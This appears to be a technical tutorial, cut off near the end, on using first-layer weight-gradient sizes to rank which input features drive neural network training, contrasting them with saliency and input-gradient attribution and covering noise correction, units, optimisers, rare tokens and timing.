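# Using gradient size to judge which input features shape neural network training, compared with saliency and attribution

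## What a weight gradient and an input gradient measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It turns a list of values, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table, into an output such as a class or a price. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples.

People who build a neural network, or have to vouch for it, often want to rank its inputs by how much each one matters. An input here is one raw coordinate of the data, such as a pixel or a table column. Two derivatives can each provide a ranking. The weight gradient is the derivative of the network's error with respect to a weight, and it sets the size of that weight's next step in training. The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to an input, with the weights held fixed. It measures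 how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. A single computation yields both gradients, but they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

### Layers, loss and backpropagation

Each unit in a neural network layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function). *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) works through a network with 3 inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 4 units, and 3 outputs. The network's first-layer weights form a matrix with 5 rows, one for each unit, and 3 columns, one for each input. The entry in row k and column j is the weight that unit k applies to input j. Column j holds every weight that multiplies input j, so it is the natural place to look for that input's effect on training.

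The loss measures how wrong the output is. Alasmary averages half the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², over the examples, where y is the right answer (the target, or label) and ŷ is the network's output. The ½ cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) omits the ½, so its gradients are twice as large, but ranking them by size gives the same order.

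For linear regression, a formula gives the best weights directly. In a network the weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions and no such formula exists, so training relies on gradient descent: compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, multiply it by a small number called the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight whose gradient is −2 rises by 0.2, and a weight whose gradient is 0 stays where it is. Up to a common factor, then, the size of a weight gradient is the size of the coming step. That is the basic reason for treating it as a sign of what is driving learning. (Some optimisers, Adam among them, rescale each gradient before the step, which loosens the link.)

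Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward pass. It gives each unit an error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's weighted sum before the activation function. At an output unit, the error signal is the error ŷ − y times the slope of the activation function. At a hidden unit, it is the sum of the next layer's error signals, each multiplied by the weight connecting the two units, times the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. In Alasmary's network, a single first-layer weight affects the total error along 12 different paths, but they don't have to be traced separately because the second layer's error signals already include the sums over everything downstream. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that a hidden unit's error signal can be zero either because the next layer doesn't use the unit's output or because the unit's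 activation function is flat at the current weighted sum, so a small change in that sum has no effect.

### Three meanings of "this input matters"

Someone who asks whether an input matters may be asking about the data, about training, or about the network as it now stands:

- Does the input predict the label?
- Is it changing the weights now?
- Does the present model's output depend on it?

How well a set of inputs predicts the label is a property of the data and doesn't depend on which network is trained. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) calls this universal predictive power and defines it as the expected loss of the best constant guess minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor that sees only those inputs. It also defines a model-based counterpart, the amount of signal that a particular model derives from those inputs. The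 two are equal for an optimal model under certain loss functions, but a network may not be optimal.

How well a feature predicts the class can differ greatly from how much a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated examples from two hidden variables that were both informative about the class, and spread each over 100 inputs. One variable indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. The other was less reliable, but the researchers gave it a larger amplitude in the inputs. With enough amplification, the trained networks preferred the less reliable variable. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and further layers increased it. ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same preference when the less reliable variable set the colour of a circle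 covering four times as many pixels as the square that carried the more reliable one. Ranking features by predictive power would put the square first in that experiment, even though the network's output depended more on the circle.

Which of those rankings a person needs depends on their purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a loan applicant, who wants to know why a model made its decision, with a biologist, who trains a model to find which variables are related to a biological outcome. An input the model doesn't use is irrelevant to the applicant, but it may still be one of the variables the biologist wants to find.

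In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the size of the input gradient to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class score, and called the result a saliency map. The map describes the model at a fixed set of weights. Baker, Calhoun and Plis (2024) object in *Spectral Introspection Identifies Group Training Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks for Neuroimaging* that gradient-based methods of this kind can explain a model's current state but not how it got there.

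One remedy is to repeat the measurement throughout training. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, did this for four networks that predict whether an immune-cell receptor binds a given fragment of protein. They scored every input at successive checkpoints and grouped the inputs whose scores rose and fell together. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) also measures at regular intervals during training. Both methods produce a series of snapshots of what the output depended on. A weight gradient taken at a single moment instead gives the change that training is about to make, before that change affects the output.

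Disagreement between two importance scores is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong. *Null importance* (2026) separates functional, statistical, risk-based and causal importance, and makes the same point about methods for interpreting models, which may conflict because they measure different things. Neither gradient can by itself establish causal importance, meaning that changing an input in the world would change the outcome that the label records.

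### One error signal, two gradients

The relation between the two gradients follows from how an input enters the first layer. Take one example with input vector x, and write W for the first-layer weight matrix and z for the vector of weighted sums that the first layer computes. For unit k,

zₖ = Wₖ₁x₁ + Wₖ₂x₂ + … + bₖ

The loss L depends on x and on W only through z. Let δₖ be the error signal at unit k, that is, ∂L/∂zₖ. In the sum above, each input stands next to a weight. Differentiating with respect to the weight leaves the input, and differentiating with respect to the input leaves the weight. The chain rule then gives

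∂L/∂Wₖⱼ = δₖxⱼ

∂L/∂xⱼ = W₁ⱼδ₁ + W₂ⱼδ₂ + …

The second line has a sum because input j feeds every unit of the layer, whereas the weight Wₖⱼ feeds only unit k. In matrix form, the weight gradient is δxᵀ and the input gradient of the loss is Wᵀδ, where ᵀ marks a transpose (rows turned into columns). δxᵀ is an outer product, a table of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of x. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, write the two formulas side by side for the derivatives of the model's output. The formulas for the loss differ only in the derivative passed down from the layers above. They point out that most architectures, including transformers and convolutional networks, multiply the data by a first weight matrix in this way. However, a convolutional network reuses the same few weights across an image, so no pixel has its own column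 of weights.

The weight gradient and the input gradient can differ widely, as in this small example. Suppose a first layer has two units and three inputs, the input vector is x = (3, 0, 1), and the error signals are δ = (0.5, −1). The weights on input 1 are (0, 0), those on input 2 are (2, −1), and those on input 3 are (1, 2).

| | Value in this example | Weights on the input | Weight gradient (its column) | Input gradient of the loss |
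|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | (0, 0) | (1.5, −3) | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Input 3 | 1 | (1, 2) | (0.5, −1) | −1.5 |

Input 1 has the largest weight gradient, but its input gradient is zero because its weights are still zero. Input 2 has a value of zero in this example, so its weights receive no update. It still has the largest input gradient, meaning that a small change in it would change the loss more than an equal change in either of the other inputs.

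Every column of the weight gradient is the same vector δ multiplied by the value of one input. Within a single example, ranking the inputs by the size of their columns is therefore the same as ranking them by the size of their values, here in the ratio 3 to 0 to 1, and the label does not affect the order. The label affects the order when the gradient is averaged over many examples, because a column then stays large if the error signal and the input vary together and shrinks if they do not. Within one example, the input gradient, by contrast, grows in proportion if all the weights on an input grow together, but contributions from different units can cancel. If the weights on input 3 were (2, 1), its input gradient would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, despite the sizeable weights.

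Saliency uses the gradient of the output, not of the loss. For a network with one output and half squared error, the input gradient of the loss is the error ŷ − y times the input gradient of the output. When the network gets an example exactly right, the gradient of the loss is therefore zero for every input, but the gradient of the output can still be large.

The shared factor also links the overall sizes of the two gradients. Ma and Ying use it to show that, for any one example, the length of the output's input gradient is at most the length of its first-layer weight gradient times the norm of W (the most that W can stretch any vector), divided by the length of x. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, builds on the same conversion from weight derivatives to input derivatives to bound how sensitive a trained network is to its inputs. Ma and Ying also trained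 a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using many learning rates and batch sizes. Solutions with large weight gradients of the output strongly tended to have large input gradients too. The two gradients can still rank individual inputs differently, as they do for inputs 1 and 2 in the table, because the bound and the experiment both concern totals over all the inputs.

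### A linear model at three points in training

The smallest model that shows the contrast has no hidden layer. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two inputs are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is y = 2x₁, so x₁ determines the answer and x₂ is irrelevant. The loss is half the squared error. W is then a single row with two columns, and the error signal is the error itself:

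ŷ − y = (w₁ − 2)x₁ + w₂x₂

At weights (0, 0), the output is always 0 and the error is −2x₁. The gradient for w₁ is the error times x₁, or −2x₁², which is −2 in every example, so all the examples push w₁ in the same direction. The gradient for w₂ is the error times x₂, or −2x₁x₂, which is −2 when the two inputs agree and +2 when they differ. The two gradients have the same size in each example and differ in size only when averaged, which gives a mean weight gradient of (−2, 0). At any other weights, the same calculation gives (w₁ − 2, w₂).

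The input gradient of the output is (w₁, w₂) for every example. Simonyan and colleagues start from this linear case, where the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, they replace the class score with its best linear approximation near the given image and read off the approximation's weights.

| Weights | Mean loss | Mean weight gradient | Input gradient of the output |
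|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 goes from the first row to the second in one step, then to (1.5, 0), and continues towards the third row in ever smaller steps. As w₁ grows, its gradient shrinks by the same amount, so the sizes of the weight gradient and the input gradient always add up to 2. The weight gradient measures how much the model still has to learn about x₁, and the input gradient measures how much it has already learned. The sum of 2 is specific to this model, but the learning signal also weakens in other models. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) find that each unit's weight gradient in a network with one hidden layer contains the same factor, the error times the input. Once some units have improved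 the prediction, the error shrinks for all of them, so the units that have learned little receive a weaker signal than before.

The input gradient of the loss would be a poor substitute for either column. For x₁, its size is 0 in the first row because the weight is zero, 1 in the second row, and 0 in the third row because the error is zero.

Predictive power is the same in all three rows. By the definition of universal predictive power, it is 2 for x₁, since knowing x₁ reduces the mean loss from 2 to 0, and 0 for x₂. At the start, (0, 0), the mean weight gradient matches these numbers in size, while the input gradient is zero for both inputs, so only the weight gradient distinguishes the useful input from the useless one. At the end, (2, 0), the weight gradient is zero for both inputs, and the input gradient distinguishes them. The weight gradient is zero for x₂ because x₂ carries no information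 about the target, and for x₁ because the model has already learned all the information x₁ carries.

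## Computing a score for each input from the weight gradients

At weights (0, 0), the running example's mean weight gradient separated the useful input from the useless one. A real network takes more work, because each input has a whole column of weights, the gradient comes from a sample of the data, and the inputs may have different units. Getting a weight-gradient score, one number per input, takes five steps:

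1. Run backpropagation at fixed weights and collect the first-layer gradients.
2. Combine the examples.
3. Combine the weights in each input's column.
4. Put the inputs on a common scale.
5. Estimate the noise that comes from using a limited number of examples.

Two people who choose differently at steps 2 to 4 can get opposite rankings from the same network.

### Averaging first or taking sizes first

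Collecting the gradients takes little extra work, because each single-example gradient is just δₖxⱼ and can be computed from the example's stored inputs and error signals. Baker and colleagues write the gradient of a whole batch as a single product of the input and error-signal matrices. Most software differentiates the mean loss of the batch, so each error signal comes back divided by the number of examples, N, and needs to be multiplied by N before use.

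The scores depend on whether we average the gradients over examples before or after taking their sizes. In the running example, the single-example gradients at (0, 0) all have size 2, so taking sizes first gives both inputs a score of 2, whereas averaging first gives 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gradient descent on the full data follows the signed average, so the weight on x₂ doesn't change, because the gradients from individual examples cancel.

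Methods that select features by input gradient have used both approaches. *Embedded methods for feature selection in neural networks* (2020) takes the absolute value of the average gradient, while *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) takes a root mean square over the examples so that positive and negative effects count equally. The root mean square suits input gradients because an input that raises the output in half the examples and lowers it in the other half does affect the output. But all the examples share each weight, and a weight can't move both ways in one step, so the size of the average gradient is a better measure of how training is about to change it. The average size is still worth keeping as a second number, since a large gap between the two shows that the gradients from different examples point in different directions.

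### Combining the weights in a column

Suppose a layer has four units, and the averaged gradients are (3, 0, 0, 0) for input A and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) for input B. Both inputs score 3 by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). The sum of absolute values ranks B higher, 6 to 3, while the largest entry ranks A higher, 3 to 1.5. Scores built from trained weights require the same choice. *Quick and Robust Feature Selection* (2020) sums the absolute weights leaving each input. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) offers both a sum and a maximum, and the maximum assumes that each unit of its selection layer selects one input.

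One reason to prefer the Euclidean length for gradients is that its square, the sum of the squared gradients down a column, is roughly proportional to how much that input's weights reduce the training loss in a small gradient-descent step. *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a step on one weight lowers the loss by about the learning rate times that weight's squared gradient.

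With that choice, the two ways of combining examples become

Gₖⱼ = average of δₖxⱼ over the examples

Sⱼ² = G₁ⱼ² + G₂ⱼ² + …

Tⱼ² = average of (δ₁² + δ₂² + …)xⱼ² over the examples

Sⱼ is the size of the column after averaging over examples. Tⱼ is the root mean square of the column's sizes for individual examples. The ratio Sⱼ²/Tⱼ² lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the examples agree.

```
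X = inputs                        # N rows, one column per input
D = first-layer error signals     # N rows, one column per unit
G = transpose(D) · X / N          # average the examples first
S2 = sum of G² down each column
T2 = average over examples of (sum of D² along the row) × X²
agreement = S2 / T2
```

In the running example at (0, 0), x₁ has net size 2 and agreement 1, and x₂ has net size 0 and agreement 0. The net size and the agreement should be reported together because a small net size can arise in two ways. When agreement is high, the input's weight gradients are small but consistent in direction, and when it is low, they are large but mostly cancel.

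Liu and colleagues define a gradient signal-to-noise ratio for each weight, which is the squared mean of the single-example gradients divided by their variance. Agreement is a bounded version of this ratio, equal to r/(1 + r) when the ratio is r. The bounded form avoids dividing by zero, which would happen for w₁ at (0, 0), where every example gives exactly −2 and the variance is zero. *Cockpit* (2021), a tool for debugging training, averages the unbounded ratio over all of a network's weights. Within a column, adding up the numerators and denominators separately, as above, is safer because a single weight with a tiny variance can otherwise dominate the average.

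Agreement is usually low even when training goes well. Liu and colleagues trained deep networks on the CIFAR image collections and measured, for each weight, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign. The average rose only from about 50 to about 56 per cent. With randomised labels, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed low throughout training. A useful input may score far below 1, so it is best to compare agreement between inputs of the same network.

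### Noise from a limited number of examples

An input whose true mean gradient is zero still gets a positive score from a finite sample, and smaller batches inflate that score more. Liu and colleagues note that the variance of an averaged gradient is the single-example variance divided by N. For x₂ at (0, 0), the gradient averaged over a batch of 100 examples has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. With a batch of 4, the standard deviation rises to 1, which is half the gradient of x₁.

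Comparing two batch sizes removes this bias. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced the method to measure gradient noise in a whole network, and Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, write out its formulas. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is the true squared length plus the noise divided by the batch size. Two batch sizes give two equations, and solving them yields the true squared length. Applied to one column, with a small batch of one example and a large batch of N, the solution is

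Uⱼ² = (N·Sⱼ² − Tⱼ²)/(N − 1)

For x₂ with N = 100, the expected Sⱼ² is 0.04 and Tⱼ² is 4, so the corrected score averages zero. For x₁, Sⱼ² and Tⱼ² are both 4. The corrected score is also 4, and its square root gives a size of 2.

If single-example gradients are out of reach, several batches of equal size will do, provided that the weights don't change between them:

```
G_1 ... G_m = first-layer gradients of m equal batches
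small = average of the squared column lengths of G_1 ... G_m
big   = squared column lengths of the average of G_1 ... G_m
U2    = (m × big − small) / (m − 1)
```

Training on several processors supplies the batch gradients without extra computation, because each processor computes its own before they are averaged. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) points out that the precision then depends on the number of processors, and that the method can't be used this way with only one. A single-processor run could save the gradients of successive batches instead.

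Some estimates of Uⱼ² will be negative, which means there isn't enough data to distinguish the input's gradient from zero. These negative values should stay in any average over repeated estimates, since dropping them would bring the bias back. Any signal-to-noise ratio should be the average signal divided by the average noise.

Comparisons between training runs need more care than comparisons between inputs. Aach and colleagues recorded gradient noise in 433 runs on images and text. For one language model, raising the learning rate 8-fold and 16-fold changed the measured noise-to-signal ratio nearly tenfold. Runs with well-tuned learning rates followed similar paths even when their batch sizes differed 16-fold.

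### Units of measurement

Suppose x₁ is a length recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, so its values become ±10 instead of ±1. The target stays the same.

| | x₁ as ±1 | x₁ as ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight gradient at zero weights | −2 | −20 |
| Fitted weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Input gradient of the output after fitting | 2 | 0.2 |
| Weight gradient after standardising x₁ | −2 | −2 |
| Weight times gradient at zero weights | 0 | 0 |

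The change of units multiplies the weight gradient by 10 and divides the fitted weight and the input gradient by 10. x₁ therefore moves up in a ranking by weight gradient and down in a ranking by input gradient, although it carries the same information as before.

Under plain gradient descent, measuring x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres makes the weight's step ten times as long. The weight then multiplies a number ten times as large, so the output moves 100 times as far. With a learning rate of 0.005, each step in millimetres halves the distance between the weight and its best value, while the same reduction in centimetres takes about 138 steps. At the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, training in millimetres would diverge. The score correctly reflects that the network learns x₁ faster in millimetres, but that speed has nothing to do with how useful x₁ is. The effect of scale can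 also last beyond the first few steps. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, amplifying a less reliable variable biased the trained networks towards it.

The usual remedy is to standardise, that is, to subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. *Efficient Wrapper Feature Selection using Autoencoder and Model Based Elimination* (2019) does this to the data before training. For a network that is already training on raw inputs, standardise only the copy of X in the score calculation:

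```
X = (X − column means of X) / column standard deviations of X
```

The result is the gradient that the same network would have if its first layer received standardised inputs. It describes a different training run from the real one, so the raw score is the one to use for predicting what the real run will do next.

Subtracting an input's mean matters as much as dividing by its scale. The averaged gradient of a weight includes the input's mean multiplied by the unit's average error signal, which is the gradient of the unit's bias. For a column of years near 2020, this term is about 2020 times the bias gradient, so the column scores high whenever the unit's error signals don't average to zero, even if the year predicts nothing.

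Standardising can also mislead. A pixel that is 1 in one image out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the pixel's gradient by about 100. Nearly constant inputs are worth listing separately.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the effect of a change of units, which divides one factor by 10 and multiplies the other by 10. But the product is zero whenever the weight is zero. In the running example, it is 0 for both inputs at (0, 0), where the gradient alone separates them perfectly. For x₁, it is −1 at (1, 0) and 0 again at (2, 0). A network that starts from small random weights avoids exact zeros, but its early products then depend heavily on the random draw.

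### Rescaling between layers

Nobody deliberately chooses the scale of a hidden layer's values. The ReLU activation function passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network computing exactly the same function. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* adjusts its weight-based scores for this reason. The same rescaling also doubles the unit's error signal and the gradients of all its incoming weights.

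This can reverse a ranking. Let the columns of two inputs be (3, 0) and (0, 2), so that the first input leads. After the rescaling of the second unit, the columns are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the other input leads. Multiplying every gradient by the length of its unit's incoming weight vector cancels the effect, since that length halves when the gradient doubles:

```
R = row lengths of (W × column standard deviations of the raw inputs)
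G = G with each row multiplied by its entry in R
```

Here G comes from standardised inputs. Unlike weight times gradient, this correction still gives a usable score to an input whose own weights are zero, as long as the unit has other nonzero weights.

Gradient descent trains the two versions differently, as it does when measurement units change. The adjusted score is suited to comparing networks, and the unadjusted score to predicting the next training step.

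### What the optimiser does with the gradient

Few large networks train by plain gradient descent. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by

−α·m/(√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam corrects the averages for their starting values, so on the first step m equals the gradient g and v equals g². The first step is therefore −α·g/(|g| + ε), which *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses. Unless g is about as small as ε, this step is approximately −α times the sign of g.

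In the running example, the first batch of 100 examples might give a gradient of −2 for w₁ and, by chance, 0.1 for w₂. Adam's first update still moves both weights by 0.001. In a layer of 100 units with no negligible gradients, every input's column of weights moves by the same length, 0.001 × √100 = 0.01, so the size of the first update can't be used to rank the inputs.

The difference emerges over later steps, as the gradient for w₂ keeps changing sign. This shrinks m towards zero but not v, so the steps get shorter. Kingma and Ba call m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) treats Adam's step as the sign of the averaged gradient multiplied by 1/√(1 + η²), where η is the gradient's standard deviation divided by its mean. That factor is the square root of the agreement defined above, computed for one weight over batches instead of single examples. So under Adam, a weight with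 a small but steady gradient can move as fast as one with a large, steady gradient.

The sign alone doesn't account for everything Adam does. For *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, Orvieto and Gower (2025) trained more than 1,300 language models and found that a simpler method using only the sign of the averaged gradient closed 96 per cent of the performance gap between plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Adam still matched that method's result with three quarters of the training budget. They also found that Adam performs close to its best when its two averages have the same decay rate. In that case, it amounts to a running estimate of each gradient's mean and variance.

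Adam reduces the effect of an input's units but does not remove it. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that multiplying a weight's entire gradient history by a constant leaves Adam's update unchanged, if ε is zero and no cap on gradient size is active. Recording x₁ in millimetres therefore does not change the step in w₁, but w₁ now multiplies numbers 10 times as large, so the output moves 10 times as far. Under gradient descent, it would move 100 times as far.

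Under any optimiser other than plain gradient descent, score the actual update as well as the gradient:

```
W0 = copy of the first-layer weights
take one optimiser step, or several
change = (W − W0) × column standard deviations of the raw inputs
update score = column lengths of change
```

This score is meant to measure how much the new weights change the units' weighted sums, so it multiplies by the standard deviation, whereas the gradient score divides by it. The update also includes the effects of momentum and weight decay, and weight decay changes a weight even when its gradient is zero.

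A single training step is sometimes too short to distinguish the inputs. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) to one. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied the exact version of this update, without momentum, and found that weights kept moving for thousands of steps while the average loss stayed flat or even rose. The length of each step depends on the number of nonzero singular values in the gradient, not their size. If a layer has at least as many units as inputs and the gradient has full rank, it follows that every input's column of weights moves by the same amount at every step. Only the net movement over many steps can then distinguish the inputs.

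*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the first updates that different datasets would cause in a language model. It uses only the signs of the gradients, because their sizes would mostly reflect how surprising each dataset is to the model, how long its target texts are and how its loss is scaled. The same problem affects comparisons of raw input scores across datasets.

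### Rare tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of weights for each one in an embedding table. Each token is in effect a separate input, equal to 1 where it occurs and 0 elsewhere. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (2023) writes the table's gradient as the outer product of this input and the error signal, so a token that is absent from a batch gets a gradient of exactly zero. Averaged over all positions in the text,

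mean gradient of a token = its frequency × its mean gradient where it occurs

Frequency can easily dominate the product. In *TIDE* (2026), Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues estimate that in training on 200 billion tokens, the rarest tokens in their example would receive about 1,660 updates and the most common about 1.66 billion. The number of updates also depends on vocabulary size. According to *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), training on 100 million tokens gives more than 100 updates to 97.6 per cent of a vocabulary of 32,000, but to only 7.3 per cent of a vocabulary of 2 million.

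Standardising removes only part of the imbalance, because the standard deviation of a rare token's input is about the square root of its frequency. If two tokens have equally large mean gradients over their occurrences, but one is a million times rarer, its standardised score is still about a thousand times lower. A more informative table lists each token's number of occurrences and its mean gradient over them, corrected for noise with N set to that number.

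Adam's updates depend on token frequency in another way. When a token returns after a very long absence, both of its running averages have decayed almost to zero, so with the default settings its first new step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. This is the upper limit that Kingma and Ba derive for the sparsest gradients. A token with a steady gradient in every batch moves by about the learning rate at each step.

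The tokens at a language model's output are the classes it predicts. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent made little or no progress on predicting rare words, while Adam improved on all of them. In their simplest model, the frequency of a class multiplies its gradient but cancels out of a sign-based update. They also produced the effect in image classifiers by adding about 10,000 rare classes to a set of handwritten digits.

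However, the cancellation can make a model underestimate rare tokens. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that a rare output token receives a large upward push when it appears and many small downward pushes in between. Adam-type optimisers shrink the large push most, because v is highest when the token appears. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of the gradient, Kar derives the probability that training settles on for a token that appears at regular intervals. When the interval equals the memory of v (about 1,000 steps at Adam's default setting), the predicted probability is 77 per cent of the token's true frequency. At ten times that interval, it is about 3 per cent. Plain gradient descent has no such bias in the same model, but neither its gradients nor Adam's updates measure a token's importance independently of its frequency.

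### Examples that pull in opposite directions

Low agreement can come from diffuse noise, or from two groups of examples that consistently push a weight in opposite directions. At (0, 0), for instance, the examples in which x₁ and x₂ agree push w₂ one way, and the rest push it equally hard the other way.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found such pairs in real data. They tracked a network's loss on every training image, picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step, and sorted them by eye. One pair consisted of images of planes against a blue sky and images of other objects against a blue sky. Strengthening the link from sky to "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. Images in such pairs had much larger gradients than randomly chosen ones,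 and during training the two groups alternated between rising and falling loss, in opposite directions.

An input score that averages gradient sizes would rank sky-coloured pixels high, while the size of the net gradient could be small when the two groups balance. The net size at a single step is also unstable when the network swings from one side to the other, so it helps to average the signed gradients over neighbouring steps. First-layer scores may be especially prone to this instability, because Rosenfeld and Risteski found that after the first few steps of training a ResNet-18, the sharpest curvature of the loss lay almost entirely in the first layer.

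If the groups are known, computing their gradients separately exposes the conflict:

```
for each group c:
    G_c = transpose(D_c) · X_c / number of examples in c
for each input, compare its columns in the different G_c:
    lengths, and the cosine of the angle between them
```

A cosine near −1 between two long columns means that the two groups' gradients push the same weights in opposite directions. Baker and colleagues split gradients by group in this way while training networks on brain scans, and tested whether the singular values differed between people with schizophrenia and controls. They found significant differences in several architectures, but they used one random seed throughout and warn that differences in the smallest singular values may be numerical noise.

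Later work has tested when such groups affect training. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained networks to tell cars from trucks until they reached the edge of stability, where each step along the most sharply curved direction of the loss overshoots and the next one comes back. They then continued training from the same weights with the learning rate either unchanged or halved. Keeping the rate unchanged led to faster learning than halving it did on mislabelled images and on images that the researchers had shifted far from their class average, but slower learning on typical and borderline images.

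The shifted images gained this advantage only when they all moved in the same direction. Shifting them equally far in random directions cut their influence along the sharpest direction by a factor of about ten and largely removed the effect. To keep the advantage, the shifted images also had to keep producing large gradients. With a loss function whose gradient vanishes once the network classifies an example confidently, the advantage passed to the mislabelled images, whose gradients stayed large.

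## Choosing when in training to measure

A weight gradient describes a single point in training. A useful input can have a small gradient at the start, a large one a little later and almost none at the end, so the ranking of features can depend on which checkpoint is used.

### Early, middle and late readings

A diagonal linear network, which has one hidden unit per input, illustrates the problem. Its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, where uⱼ is the weight from input j to its hidden unit and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. As before, the inputs are independent and equal to +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The target is now 2x₁ + x₂, so both inputs are useful and x₁ matters more. All four weights start at 0.01.

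The mean gradient for uⱼ is vⱼ(uⱼvⱼ − cⱼ), where cⱼ is the input's coefficient in the target, 2 or 1. The table shows training with very small steps, and "time" is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Time | Gradient size for u₁ | Gradient size for u₂ | Movement of u₁ | Movement of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
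| 7 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

At time 3.5, the gradient for input 2 is about six times the gradient for input 1. Input 2 is driving learning at that moment, but only because the network has already learned nearly everything that input 1 offers. Someone who measured only then could dismiss input 1, even though it is the more important input.

The last two columns record what the network learned earlier. Under plain gradient descent, a weight's total movement equals the sum of all its steps, so computing it doesn't require storing the individual gradients. It only requires keeping a copy of the initial weights and, at each checkpoint, computing the update score described earlier with that copy as W0.

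It is worth logging this movement alongside the noise-corrected gradient score. An early gradient score shows which inputs the untrained network can start to learn from, and a score in mid-training shows what it is learning at that point. Late in training, a small score can't distinguish a useless input from one that the network has already learned, as at (2, 0) in the earlier linear model, but the movement log usually can. (With weight decay, the gradient at convergence balances the decay instead of vanishing.)

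A weight that rises and then returns to its starting value has zero net movement, although its input may have mattered in between. The weights on useless inputs also move, because batch noise makes them drift. Adding a column of random numbers to the data before training gives a baseline for that drift.

Summing over training can also show where a change came from. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) splits each gradient of a language model into three components and adds up each component's effect on a learned feature over all training steps to find out which components produced the feature.

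### Inputs that matter only in combination

Measuring at the start of training has the advantage that the network has not yet learned anything that could hide an input. But some inputs carry no information about the label on their own. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied an extreme case called sparse parity. Each example has n inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k of them, which the learner has to identify.

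If k = 2 and y = x₁x₂, the label is +1 half the time whatever the value of x₁, so x₁ alone does not predict it, although x₁ and x₂ together determine it. For larger k, any group of inputs that leaves out a relevant one is also uncorrelated with the label. In a linear model with zero weights, the mean weight gradient is therefore zero for every input, relevant or not.

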